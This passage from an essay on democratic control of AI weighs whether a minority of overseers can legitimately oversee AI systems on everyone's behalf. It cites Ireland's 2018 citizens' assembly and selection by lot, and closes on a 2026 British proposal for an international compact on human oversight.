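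This objection holds for an unaccountable minority, but if it rules out every kind of control by a few, it also counts against existing democracies. In a town of 5,000 voters, no one personally controls the outcome even when everybody votes. Most people in democracies already leave interest rates to central bankers and trials to judges. They collectively control these experts to the extent that they can change the law, dismiss the people who appoint the experts, and learn enough to know when to do so. A minority that oversees AI could work in the same way.

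It is less certain that the majority would keep using those powers. Tocqueville thought that people who leave everything to a guardian soon become bad at choosing one. The evidence on delegation gives some support to that worry, because people who find political choices painful may also be glad to leave them to a committee of enthusiasts. The enthusiasts may want different things from everybody else. People who like overseeing AI systems are probably more technical, more ambitious and fonder of rules than most people, and they might have little sympathy for interests such as playing in a cello quartet.

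Choosing the overseers by lot would help with this. Ireland did something similar before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens, selected to be broadly representative of the country, spent five weekends hearing from experts and campaigners, and recommended a change in the law. Parliament considered the recommendations and put the constitutional question to a referendum, where about two-thirds of voters voted for the change. A small group did most of the learning, but all voters could take part in the decision. If the town with the reservoir drew 100 new overseers by lot every year, all 5,000 adults could serve once within fifty years, and most residents would know somebody who had served.

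But an overseer with one year's service will understand less than one who has loved the subject since childhood, so the town would probably want some of each. Specialists could investigate and explain their findings to the ordinary members, who could then decide. The specialists would have a good deal of influence over what the others believed, as civil servants do over new ministers today.

Even the best version of this arrangement would do nothing for personal agency. Someone who never served, never voted and spent his life in a hoverchair would live in a society under human control but would not direct his own life. Having neighbours who oversaw the AI would not make him worse off, though, and he could join them if he changed his mind.

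On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An agreement like this could give overseers legal authority and some of the information they need. Each country would still have to train overseers who could use both, and decide who could vote them out.
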